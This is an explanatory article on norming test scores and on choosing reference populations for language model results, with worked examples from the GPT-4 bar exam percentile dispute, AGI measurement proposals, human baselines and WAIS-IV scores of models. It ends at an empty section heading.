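# Norming language model scores: choosing a reference population and testing whether human norms apply

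## How a reference population gives a test score meaning

In psychological and educational testing, norming turns a raw test score into a position within a defined group of people. It converts a child's answers on an intelligence test into an IQ and an applicant's answers on an admissions test into a percentile. Angoff (1970), in *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores*, treats norms as one of the devices that give scores "the kind of meaning they need". Researchers now give many of the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model's score also needs a comparison group, but researchers have not agreed on one.

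A score of 42 out of 60 could be a poor result on an easy test or an excellent one on a hard test, and the score alone doesn't show which. To interpret it, we need other people's scores for comparison. Hoover's *Norm-Referenced Measurement* makes the general point that a count of correct answers seldom has an absolute interpretation.

Suppose the adults of some country average 36 on this test, with a standard deviation of 6. (The standard deviation measures spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean.) A score of 42 is then one standard deviation above average, and about 84% of adults score lower. If the country's final-year engineering students average 48, also with a standard deviation of 6, the same 42 correct answers are one standard deviation below their average, and only about 16% of them score lower. Both percentages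 are correct, but they compare the score with different groups.

| How the score is expressed | Against all adults (mean 36) | Against engineering students (mean 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 42 | 42 |
| z-score | +1 | −1 |
| IQ-type score | 115 | 85 |
| Percentile, if scores are bell-shaped | 84th | 16th |

### Percentile ranks and standard scores

Each column is based on a reference population, the defined group to which a score is compared. Developers can rarely test the whole population, so they test some of its members, called the norm sample. The norms are the distribution of scores in that sample.

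The most direct way to use norms is to count. A percentile rank is the percentage of the reference population scoring below a given score, with half of those tied on that score included:

PR = 100 × (cf − 0.5f) / n

Here n is the size of the norm sample, f is the number of people who got exactly the score in question, and cf is the number who got that score or a lower one. *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of course notes, has a worked table for 52 test takers. Three of them score exactly 31 and 38 score 31 or less, so the percentile rank of 31 is 100 × (38 − 1.5) / 52, or about 70. Subtracting 1.5 counts half of the three ties as below 31, a compromise between counting all of them, which would give about 73, and counting none, which would give about 67.

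The same gain in score can change a percentile rank by different amounts. In the same table, one more correct answer moves a person from the 13th percentile to the 28th when the score rises from 26 to 27, where scores are crowded, but only from the 94th to the 98th when it rises from 35 to 36, near the top. Averaging percentile ranks therefore gives no meaningful result.

A standard score keeps the spacing of the raw scores and expresses each one as a distance from the population mean:

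z = (X − M) / SD

X is the raw score, and M and SD are the mean and standard deviation of the reference population. Most published scales rescale z to avoid decimals and minus signs. A deviation IQ is 100 + 15z, which gives the 115 and 85 in the table above, and a T-score, common in personality testing, is 50 + 10z. These scales don't use the older definition of IQ, a ratio of "mental age" to actual age.

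Converting z = 1 to "84th percentile" assumes that the scores are normally distributed. Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025) point out in *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, that a linear formula such as the one for z does not change the shape of the distribution. If the raw scores are skewed, the z-scores are too, and the normal curve gives the wrong percentile. For example, the 52 scores in the course notes have a mean of about 29.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a score of 27 has a z of about −0.8. That is the 21st percentile on a normal curve, but counting the scores puts it at the 28th.

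Developers can avoid this problem by normalising, which means finding each raw score's percentile rank and assigning it the z-score that has that rank on a normal curve. On a test with normalised scores, an IQ of 115 is at the 84th percentile by construction. However, equal gaps between normalised scores need not reflect equal gaps in anything else. Timmerman and colleagues explain that it is in general safe to use normalised scores only as an ordering.

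### Drawing the norm sample

Everything above depends on the norm sample resembling the population. Random selection is the ideal, but developers hardly ever manage it, because there may be no register of the population, data protection rules may close the register that exists, and some of the people selected refuse. Timmerman and colleagues describe the usual substitute, quota sampling. Developers choose characteristics related to the test score, such as age, education and region. They use official statistics to find how common each combination is, then recruit until the sample has the same mix. Stratified random sampling has a similar aim, but the developer divides the population into strata and draws people at random from each. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015), developers of intelligence tests often match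 their samples to the census on race and ethnicity, parental education, socioeconomic status and region.

Quotas that match a sample to the population on education don't correct for other differences between volunteers and equally educated people who don't volunteer. Weighting doesn't either, because it only makes some volunteers count for more. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA), whose review model many test reviewers use, advises against giving anyone from an under-represented group a weight above 2.

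The size of a reference sample matters most for extreme scores. Under EFPA's *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025), fewer than 200 people is too few for most purposes, and a sample used for high-stakes decisions is adequate at 300 and good at 400. With 200 people, the standard error of the mean is 0.071 standard deviations, or about one IQ point, which is tolerable in the middle of the scale. But only about two of the 200 score above the 99th percentile, so the ranking of any test taker with a near-perfect score, human or not, depends on who those two happened to be.

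Many tests have several sets of norms. Raw scores on intelligence tests rise through childhood, peak in early adulthood and then decline, so even an able ten-year-old would look slow compared with the whole population. A teacher wants to know how the child compares with other ten-year-olds. An employer choosing among applicants of all ages may want a single comparison that ignores age.

Whether to use separate norms for boys and girls is harder to decide. Boys show more conduct problems than girls on the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, a screening tool for children. With separate norms, the same raw conduct score looks more alarming in a girl, because it is rarer among girls. Separate norms allow for a typical difference between the sexes, but they also hide a real difference in how common the problem is. Choosing a reference population therefore partly means deciding which differences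 between people a score should hide. Timmerman and colleagues say the choice about sex should depend on the purpose of the test. They advise against norms by race or ethnicity because they think such norms carry a risk of stigma and add little once education and socioeconomic status are known.

Dividing a reference population into subgroups also requires a larger sample, because each subgroup needs enough people of its own. Continuous norming reduces the number needed. Instead of treating each age group separately, the developer fits a curve for how the whole distribution of scores changes with age, so data from eight-year-olds also inform the norms for nine-year-olds. EFPA reports that continuous norming with eight age groups of 70 people each can be as accurate as separate norms with 200 people per group, provided that the statistical assumptions hold.

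The main American code of practice for testing is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, produced jointly by the national associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). Two of its standards, which *Norms and Standardized Scores* reproduces from the 2014 edition, bear directly on the choice of population. Under Standard 5.8, norms should refer to "clearly described populations" that include people "with whom test users will ordinarily wish to compare their own examinees". A well-documented sample of naval cadets fails the second condition if test users don't want to compare their patients with naval cadets. Standard 5.9 covers documentation of the population, the sampling procedure, the participation rate, any weighting, the dates of testing (because norms become outdated) and the precision of the norms.

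Norms also assume that later test takers take the test in the same way as the norm sample. Timmerman and colleagues want the norms for a test sold in digital form to come from that form, not from paper. Consistency matters, according to the Institute of Medicine, because extra guidance from an examiner makes a person look more able than they are, while leaving out the standard instructions or examples makes them look less able.

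### Scores without a ranking

A test score can be useful without ranking the test taker. A criterion-referenced score describes what someone can do, judged against a fixed standard, while a norm-referenced score gives their position in a group. The Institute of Medicine uses the example of a driving test, which people pass or fail without learning how they rank among the nation's drivers. Someone can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. In a strong year, even the lowest-ranked candidate may pass a licensing exam, and the best student in a weak class may be unable to do long division.

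One way to set the standard is to ask trained experts where the cut-off should fall; EFPA regards fewer than five judges as too few and 15 or more as excellent. Another is to collect data on an outcome that matters, such as a diagnosis or later job performance, and put the cut-off where the test best separates people with that outcome from those without it.

Hoover doubts that criterion-referenced scores are entirely free of norms, since judging whether performance is adequate depends on some idea of what people normally manage. That seems right about many school examinations, but it is less convincing where the task itself sets the standard. Whether a pilot has landed an aircraft, for example, doesn't depend on how other pilots perform. A rank can also be mistaken for a standard. Timmerman and colleagues note that the usual cut-offs on the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire label the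 most extreme 10% of children "abnormal" and the next 10% "borderline". Without separate evidence that the top tenth have a disorder, these labels only indicate percentile ranges, as do the verbal labels attached to bands of IQ.

### Taking account of the questions

Norms show how other people scored, but they don't account for how the particular questions on a test affect a raw score. Forty-two correct answers on an easy form of a test reflect less ability than 42 on a hard form. Partly for this reason, Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, advises testing programmes against reporting untransformed raw scores.

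Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that deals with people and questions together. Its basic idea is that the chance of a correct answer depends on how the test taker's ability compares with the difficulty of the item. In the two-parameter version,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the test taker answers the item correctly. θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is one half. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. For a test taker one unit above an item's difficulty, P is 0.73 if a = 1 and 0.88 if a = 2. For one who is one unit below, P is 0.27 if a = 1 and 0.12 if a = 2. An item whose discrimination is near zero is almost useless, since strong and weak test takers do about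 equally well on it. A three-parameter version adds a minimum value of P to account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

Analysts estimate the item parameters from many test takers' answers, and can then estimate θ for anyone who has answered some of the items. Two people who answered different questions can receive comparable estimates if the analysts have placed both sets of questions on one scale, typically through items that the sets share. Even if two people each have 42 correct answers, their estimates can differ, because the two-parameter model gives more weight to more discriminating items. According to Moses, the estimates use more of the information in the answers, but test takers find them harder to understand, and it is arguably unfair not to say which questions count for more.

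IRT still needs a reference population. The scale of θ has no natural zero, so analysts usually fix it by giving some group of test takers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A θ of 1 then means one standard deviation above that group's mean. The independence from particular questions holds only if a single ability lies behind the answers, answers to different items are otherwise unrelated, and the formula fits the data. Moses calls these strong assumptions, and they concern the test takers as well as the test.

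### Why a model's score has no agreed population

A language model benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with known answers or a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. The usual result is a raw score, most often the share of items the model got right. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of attempts to apply psychological measurement to language models, compares benchmarks with psychological tests and finds differences in nearly every respect, including the sample of test takers. Developers of psychological tests need a large sample to estimate the properties of the items and to build norms, but a benchmark can run on a single model, so its builders have no practical need for a norm sample.

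Ye and colleagues list norming among the field's critical gaps. They find that researchers report a model's score raw, compare it with human norms, or compare it with whatever other models are available. A raw score is as hard to interpret as the earlier 42 out of 60. Using human norms tacitly assumes that the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. A handful of models chosen for availability doesn't represent any defined population, and it changes with every release. Ye and colleagues conclude that the right reference population "remains undefined", and leave open whether norming in the traditional sense can apply to language models at all. Their account is a judgement about the field without a count of studies, so it doesn't show which practice is most common. Their description of the options fits well with the *Standards*, because none of the three comes with a population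 that a test developer could defend under Standard 5.8.

A usable norm must meet three conditions, one of which is a defined population. Defining a human population takes work, but censuses exist and everyone agrees on what counts as one person. Nobody keeps a census of language models, and it is unclear whether two versions of a model, or a model and its modified copies, should count once or several times.

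Norms also need a stable test taker under standard conditions. Ye and colleagues report that researchers have no shared rules for the wording of prompts, a model's background instructions, or settings such as temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. They add that a single model's profile can shift dramatically with the prompt. An examiner's stray hint may raise a person's score somewhat, but if a change of prompt can move a model from one end of a scale to the other, it is unclear whose score the norms should convert.

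The remaining condition is that the test measures the same construct in the test taker as in the norm sample. A construct is the unobserved property behind the answers, such as extraversion or verbal reasoning. The test taker need not belong to the norm population, so human norms don't fail merely because a language model is not human. Timmerman and colleagues explain that clinicians judge the effects of a suspected brain injury by comparing the patient with healthy people of similar age and education, because the patient may no longer be one of them. The comparison works because there is good reason to think that a memory test measures memory in both. Psychologists do not take this for granted even among healthy people. Before a publisher applies norms from one country to another, EFPA generally expects studies showing that a given score reflects the same level of the construct in both language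 versions of the test (a part of what statisticians call measurement invariance), even though a Dutch and a Spanish test taker have far more in common than either has with a language model.

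## Which people to compare with: one score, several percentiles

Even if a test measures the same thing in a language model as in people, the model's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. For example, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this score at about the 90th percentile of test takers but did not explain which test takers it meant.

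Martínez (2023), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, worked out where the same score would fall in other groups. Half of the exam is multiple choice and the other half is essays and practical exercises. Each half is worth 200 points, and GPT-4 scored 158 on the first and 140 on the second.

| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written half (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
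| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

The comparison with people who passed has two figures because Martínez reports the 45th percentile in his results section and the 48th in his abstract. The 48th may come from an earlier version of the paper, in which he estimated the spread of scores differently.

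### Where the 90th percentile came from

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles for total scores. Illinois used to publish charts for its own, similar exam. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam took their percentile from the Illinois results for February 2019.

Many of the people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it. Reshetar (2022), NCBE's director of assessment, estimates that repeaters made up about 62% of test takers nationally in February 2019 but only 23% that July. The average multiple-choice score was 134.0 in February and 141.1 in July. In July, first-time takers averaged 145.1 and repeaters averaged 129.1.

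Every exam reuses some earlier questions, and NCBE compares the answers to them to put scores from different dates on one scale, so harder questions do not explain the difference. A score of 298 stands for the same performance in both months, but it beats a larger share of test takers in February. The pattern continued in 2025, when repeaters made up 61% of test takers in February and 19% in July, according to The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026). These figures can miss some repeaters because states count only earlier attempts in the same state.

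### Estimating a rank among first-time takers

The July chart gives the 68th percentile, but it also includes repeaters. No official chart covers first-time takers alone, so Martínez estimated their distribution. He started from their average multiple-choice score in 2019, 143.8. NCBE scales written scores to have the same average as multiple-choice scores, so he doubled this figure to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam.

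He also needed a standard deviation, which NCBE does not publish. If scores are normally distributed, the mean, a pass mark and the share of people who fail are enough to work it out:

SD = (c − M) / z

Here c is the pass mark, M is the mean, and z is the z-score that cuts off the failing share at the bottom of a normal distribution. New York's pass mark is 266. According to The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2022* (2023), 73% of the state's first-time takers passed that year, so 27% failed. The lowest 27% of a normal distribution lies below z = −0.61, which gives

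SD = (266 − 287.6) / −0.61 ≈ 35

GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or about 0.3 standard deviations. About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, which matches the published 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. In the distribution above, about 31% of first-time takers score below 270 and another 31% score between 270 and 298. GPT-4 therefore beats about 31 of every 69 remaining takers, or about 45%. He did the same for each half of the exam, removing scores below 135, but this is rougher because a candidate can generally pass with one weak half if the other is strong enough.

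These estimates combine a national mean from 2019 with one state's pass rate, and they are sensitive to the inputs. With New York's July pass rate of 75%, the standard deviation falls to 32, and GPT-4 is at the 63rd percentile of first-time takers and the 47th of those who passed. If the mean also comes from July (145.1, doubled to 290.2), GPT-4 is at the 59th percentile of first-time takers. Doubling the mean may also be inaccurate, because NCBE's scaling matches the two averages for everyone who sits the exam in a state, which doesn't guarantee that they match for first-time takers alone.

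None of these changes puts a score of 298 at the 90th percentile. With a mean of 287.6, that would require a standard deviation of about 8. More than 99% of New York's first-time takers would then pass, but about a quarter of them actually fail.

### The reply, and what survives the dispute

Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, who conducted the original research with two colleagues, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from February 2019, before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason addresses the objection about repeaters, since most of the people who sat that exam had failed it before.

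The final version of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) relies much less on rank. It reports a score of 297 for GPT-4, one point lower than OpenAI's figure, and compares this with the states' pass marks, which run from 260 to 273. This comparison is criterion-referenced, so the choice of population doesn't affect it. Martínez accepts that the written scores would have to be wildly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed.

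The written scores are less certain than the multiple-choice scores. Two members of Katz's team, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked GPT-4's answers against sample answers released by state bars. The team acknowledges that it could not reproduce the official process, in which trained graders follow detailed guidelines and first practise on a common set of essays until their marks agree. A marking error that hardly affects whether GPT-4 passes can still change its percentile a lot, because scores are crowded in the middle of the distribution. Martínez estimates that scoring nine points lower on the written half would move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on that half.

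The comparison group also affects how much models appear to improve. OpenAI put GPT-3.5, the previous model, at about the 10th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 90th, a gain of 80 percentile points. Among first-time takers, Martínez puts the two models at the 2nd and 62nd percentiles, a gain of 60.

The February chart shows how GPT-4 would have ranked among the people who sat the Illinois exam that month, which few readers of the announcement wanted to know. First-time takers are a better group for comparing the model with new law graduates, since nobody appears in the figures twice and repeated failures don't pull the average down. The people who passed are closer to "lawyers", but their scores date from before they had practised law. They also had little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a rank among them partly reflects how much effort they put into points they didn't need.

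### Ordinary adults, educated adults and specialists

The bar exam already has human test takers, so the dispute was about which of them to count. Researchers who build a general test for AI systems have to choose a comparison group and then recruit its members.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a large sample of people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. People would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. For each faculty, researchers would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

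Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They want to sample widely, but they also want to know how systems will perform in real situations, which call for knowledge that people typically develop by adulthood and through formal education.

This restriction can change a system's percentile. Suppose a fifth of adults lack the required education, and a system outperforms all of them and 60% of adults overall. It then outperforms only half of the educated adults (40 of every 80), so it falls from the 60th percentile to the 50th. In practice the two groups' scores overlap and the drop would be smaller, but a system near the median could easily be above the median of one population and below that of the other.

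The proposal also does not specify which country's adults the sample should represent. The choice matters for any task that involves language, schooling or general knowledge. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) treats the whole world population as the ideal target, but even a norm for that population could mostly reflect a few large countries.

Percentiles on ten separate faculties also don't give an overall percentile. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but this follows only for each faculty taken separately, not for all ten together. A system exactly at the median on every faculty outperforms on all ten only the people who are below the median on every one. If the faculties were unrelated, that would be fewer than one person in a thousand (0.5 multiplied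 by itself ten times). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be larger, but still less than half.

The claim is safer at the top of the scale. If a system is at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, at most 1% of people beat it on each one, so at most 10% beat it on at least one. It therefore outperforms at least 90% of the sample on all ten. Burnell and colleagues list the main sources of uncertainty as the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks isolate the intended faculty, and randomness in the system's answers. Extreme percentiles are also uncertain because they depend on who happened to join the human sample.

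A representative sample of adults is a sensible comparison group for checking whether a system lacks knowledge or skills that most people have. It is much less useful for judging professional work. Few adults have studied law, so a system could outperform nearly all of them on a legal test and still be worse than almost any lawyer.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weights of 10% to ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that also underlies most major intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

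GPT-5's 57% is the weighted share of the listed abilities that the model showed. It is a criterion-referenced score, not a percentile, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperformed 57% of well-educated adults. GPT-5 got the full 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing new information in long-term memory. The researchers used the "well-educated adult" to decide what to include. General knowledge, for example, covers what most well-educated people know or have at least come across.

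The comparison lacks a sample of well-educated adults who have taken the same tests. The tests include calculus, musical judgement and keeping a beat, and plenty of educated people are poor at one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want capabilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, not the combined skills of all such people. But a person can have most of the common abilities without having all of them. If 90% of well-educated adults passed each of the ten parts, and passing one part was unrelated to passing another, only about 35% would pass all ten. Without human results, it is hard to tell whether a score of 100% would describe a typical well-educated adult or one with an unusually wide range of abilities.

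The definition also deliberately leaves out specialist knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and say the score does not directly predict automation.

Specialists are the natural comparison group for testing whether a system knows as much as the people who do a particular job. They are hard to sample because there are few of them, their time is expensive, and an expert in one part of a field may know little about another. For the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues recruited a few dozen virologists with doctoral-level training and, to address the last problem, gave each one questions from their own areas of expertise. They then compared a model with each expert on the questions that expert had answered. The model's percentile is the share of experts it outperformed.

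This is fair to the experts, since nobody loses points for questions outside their specialty. It also means that the percentile comes from comparing the model with each expert separately, on different sets of questions, unlike an ordinary percentile rank, which is a position in a single distribution of scores. The model can outscore an expert by a single answer, and with so few experts, each comparison accounts for two or three percentile points. The experts are also a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers were able to recruit, so the result describes those virologists better than it describes the profession.

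Readers can also easily underrate a percentile among specialists. A system at the 30th percentile of specialists scores below most of them, but it may still do better on the subject than nearly everyone else.

### Recruiting and testing the comparison group

Most benchmarks have nothing as carefully defined as these proposals, but they often have a human baseline. This is the performance of some group of people on the benchmark, whether or not anyone chose the group to represent a population. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed human baselines from 115 studies and found faults including small convenience samples, different items for people and models, and scores without an estimate of uncertainty.

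These faults can easily change a conclusion. Suppose a model outscores 18 of 20 people, which puts it at the 90th percentile of that sample. If the 20 were drawn at random from the population, a 95% confidence interval for the model's percentile in that population would run from about the 70th to the 97th. That range is wider than the 22-point gap between the February and July figures for GPT-4. If the 20 were the researchers' colleagues, the interval would be too narrow, because it allows only for chance and not for how colleagues differ from the population.

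Researchers often save money by giving people only some of the questions that the model answers. If those questions are harder than the rest, the model looks better than it is. The simplest remedy is to rescore the model on only the questions that people answered.

Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which population interests them before recruiting anyone, recruit enough people to detect the difference that matters, use the same items for people and models, and report uncertainty. They also provide a checklist for reporting how a baseline was made. Much of this is already ordinary practice in psychological testing under the *Standards*.

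Testing conditions matter too, even when the people stay the same. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *HumanVQA* for benchmarks of questions about images, starting with a review of 101 papers that introduced such benchmarks. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit for the people tested, and one gave the screen resolution.

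Kang and colleagues then recruited 100 people online to answer questions from ten of the benchmarks, with each question reduced to two answer choices. In one condition, participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. In the other, they read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked. Participants' average accuracy was 66.9% in the first condition and 81.0% in the second. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the human average in the first condition, but only six did in the second. Every participant worked under both conditions, so differences between participants can't explain the gap.

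People can do better than they did even in the more generous condition. On V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, while participants in the new study reached 60.6% at best. The comparison is approximate because the questions and answer formats differed. But Kang and colleagues point out that people may be unable to make out small targets on a screen of fixed size. A model that beats them on such images may owe part of its advantage to the display. The researchers recommend letting people zoom in or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

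*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological evaluations of their models. Under this standard, a developer with a human baseline should report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how it recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer without a baseline should explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

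## Intelligence tests with human norms given to models

Intelligence tests come with published norm tables, so a researcher can give a test to a language model and look up an IQ-type score. The tables work well for people whose mix of abilities is fairly common in the norm sample. Language models often have combinations of strengths and weaknesses that hardly any person has, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

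### From subtest scores to an IQ

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, fourth edition (WAIS-IV), consists of subtests, each with one kind of task, such as defining words or repeating digits. The subtests form four groups, called indexes: verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning (visual puzzles), working memory (holding information in mind and manipulating it) and processing speed.

A psychologist first looks up the raw score on each subtest in a table for the person's age group, which gives a scaled score with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The psychologist then adds the scaled scores within each index and looks up the sum in a second table, which gives an index score with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A full-scale IQ combines all four indexes.

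The second table does more than average. The working memory index normally uses two subtests, Digit Span and Arithmetic. Someone who gets the maximum scaled score of 19 on both is 3 standard deviations above the mean on each, but their index score is 150, which is 3.33 standard deviations above the mean. Fewer people do extremely well on both subtests than on either one. If two z-scores have a correlation of r, their average has a standard deviation of

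SD = √((1 + r) / 2)

If two standardized scores have a correlation of 0.6, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.89. An average of 3 is then 3 / 0.89, or about 3.35 standard deviations above the mean, which is 150 on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The conversion table therefore depends on how abilities correlate in people, and a model gets the same conversion even if its abilities correlate differently.

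### What the 2024 models scored

*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) reports results for ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on parts of the WAIS-IV. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for the six of these models that could process images, alongside newer work.

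The researchers turned the test items into written prompts, with pictures where necessary, and kept most of the manual's instructions. The verbal subtests covered general knowledge, word meanings, similarities between two things and everyday social reasoning. In the working memory subtests, models repeated or reordered digits, solved arithmetic problems and sorted mixed letters and numbers. The visual subtests were Matrix Reasoning (completing a pattern), Visual Puzzles (choosing the pieces that make up a shape), Figure Weights (balancing a scale) and Picture Completion (spotting what is missing from a picture).

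Two clinical psychologists trained on the WAIS-IV divided the scoring between them and agreed on scores for ambiguous answers. A model has no age, so the researchers chose to use the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
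| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

The perceptual reasoning scores in this table come from the 2024 paper. The 2026 paper gives 50 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 52 for Claude 3 Opus. This is probably a mistake, because Gemini's subtest scores add up to more than Claude's.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verbal score of 145 is at the 99.9th percentile, and its perceptual reasoning score of 81 is at the 10th. The other five models were below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning. Claude's 64-point gap between the two indexes was the joint smallest of the six models, but only about 0.2% of people in the norm sample had a gap that large.

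### Ceilings and floors

A test has a ceiling if its hardest questions are too easy to measure the test taker's full ability. The forward version of Digit Span stops at nine digits. All ten models repeated nine digits, as did 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 in the norm sample, so the result can't show whether a model would fail at ten digits or at a thousand. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered* describes an early example, in which ChatGPT got the highest possible scores on two verbal subtests.

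A ceiling also hides differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus both scored 150 on the working memory index. On a letter and number sorting task that didn't count towards the index, GPT-4o got the maximum of 19 and Claude 3 Opus got 14, at the 91st percentile.

The percentiles for such high scores are also weakly supported, because norm samples contain very few people at the extremes. On a normal curve, only about one person in 2,300 scores above 150, so a percentile of "above 99.9" depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

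Floors cause the opposite problem. All six models got a scaled score of 1 on Picture Completion. A model that gets a few items right can receive the same scaled score as one that gets none right, so early progress doesn't show. The low score also doesn't show whether a model couldn't work out what was missing or couldn't make out the picture.

Some of the extreme scores partly reflect how the researchers adapted the test. A person hears the digits once and has to remember them, while a model can refer back to them in its prompt as it answers. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that access to the full text gave models an advantage on some tasks. The researchers also left in phrases such as "Listen", which put models at a disadvantage because some replied that they couldn't hear. A norm table can't show whether a subtest adapted in this way still measures memory, which is a question of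 construct equivalence.

### Missing subtests and uneven composites

No model in the study received a full-scale IQ. The researchers left out the processing speed subtests because they saw no clear way to follow the standard procedure, and the manual requires that index for a full-scale score. Averaging the other three indexes would assume that a model's processing speed is in line with its other abilities. That assumption is reasonable for many people but poor for a model whose known indexes differ by 64 points or more.

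The choice of substitute subtest can also change an index considerably. The perceptual reasoning index normally includes Block Design, in which people arrange physical cubes. The researchers replaced it with Figure Weights, as the test's rules allow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10 on Figure Weights, which brought the total for its three subtests to 20 and gave the index of 81. It scored 1 on Picture Completion, the other possible substitute. Using that score instead would have made its total 11, slightly above the 9 that gave GPT-4o an index of 58.

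Composite scores can mislead even when no subtest is missing. Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on phones, scored 19 for general knowledge, 4 for vocabulary and 1 for saying how two things are alike. The norm table converts these scores to a verbal comprehension index of 89, at the 23rd percentile. A person with that index would probably be slightly below average on all three subtests, but Gemini Nano was at the top on one and near the bottom on the other two. Gemini Pro 1.0's index was at the 98th percentile, although its score for saying how things are alike was only at the 25th.

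A composite score is informative about people because their abilities tend to be correlated. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that this pattern also holds across models for verbal comprehension and working memory, but not when they include perceptual reasoning. The evidence for both conclusions is weak because the study tested only ten models, only six of them took the visual subtests, and many scores were at a ceiling or a floor, where correlations are hard to estimate.

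This difficulty arose well before modern language models. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, gave the verbal part of a Wechsler test for young children to ConceptNet 4, a database of common-sense facts with software for answering questions. Its scores varied so much between subtests that they warned against concluding that it had a four-year-old's verbal abilities. They recommended children's IQ tests only as an objective way to evaluate and compare AI systems.

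### Newer models and pictures

The perceptual reasoning scores are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models do far better on visual problems. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote visual problems modelled on the WAIS-IV for a new benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 29% of the pattern problems right, 31% of the balance-scale problems and 53% of the problems about missing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, got 80%, 97% and 80%. These are raw scores on new items without human norms, so they can't replace the 50s in the table above.

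The 2026 paper describes models' visual abilities as "stubbornly weak" and suggests that fixing them may take a different architecture. Its own results for the newest model don't fit this well. On the balance-scale problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 62% with the written version and 28% with pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97% on both. Scores for spotting missing details improved more slowly, but still rose from 63% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 80% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

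### Eighteen models on a test from 1996

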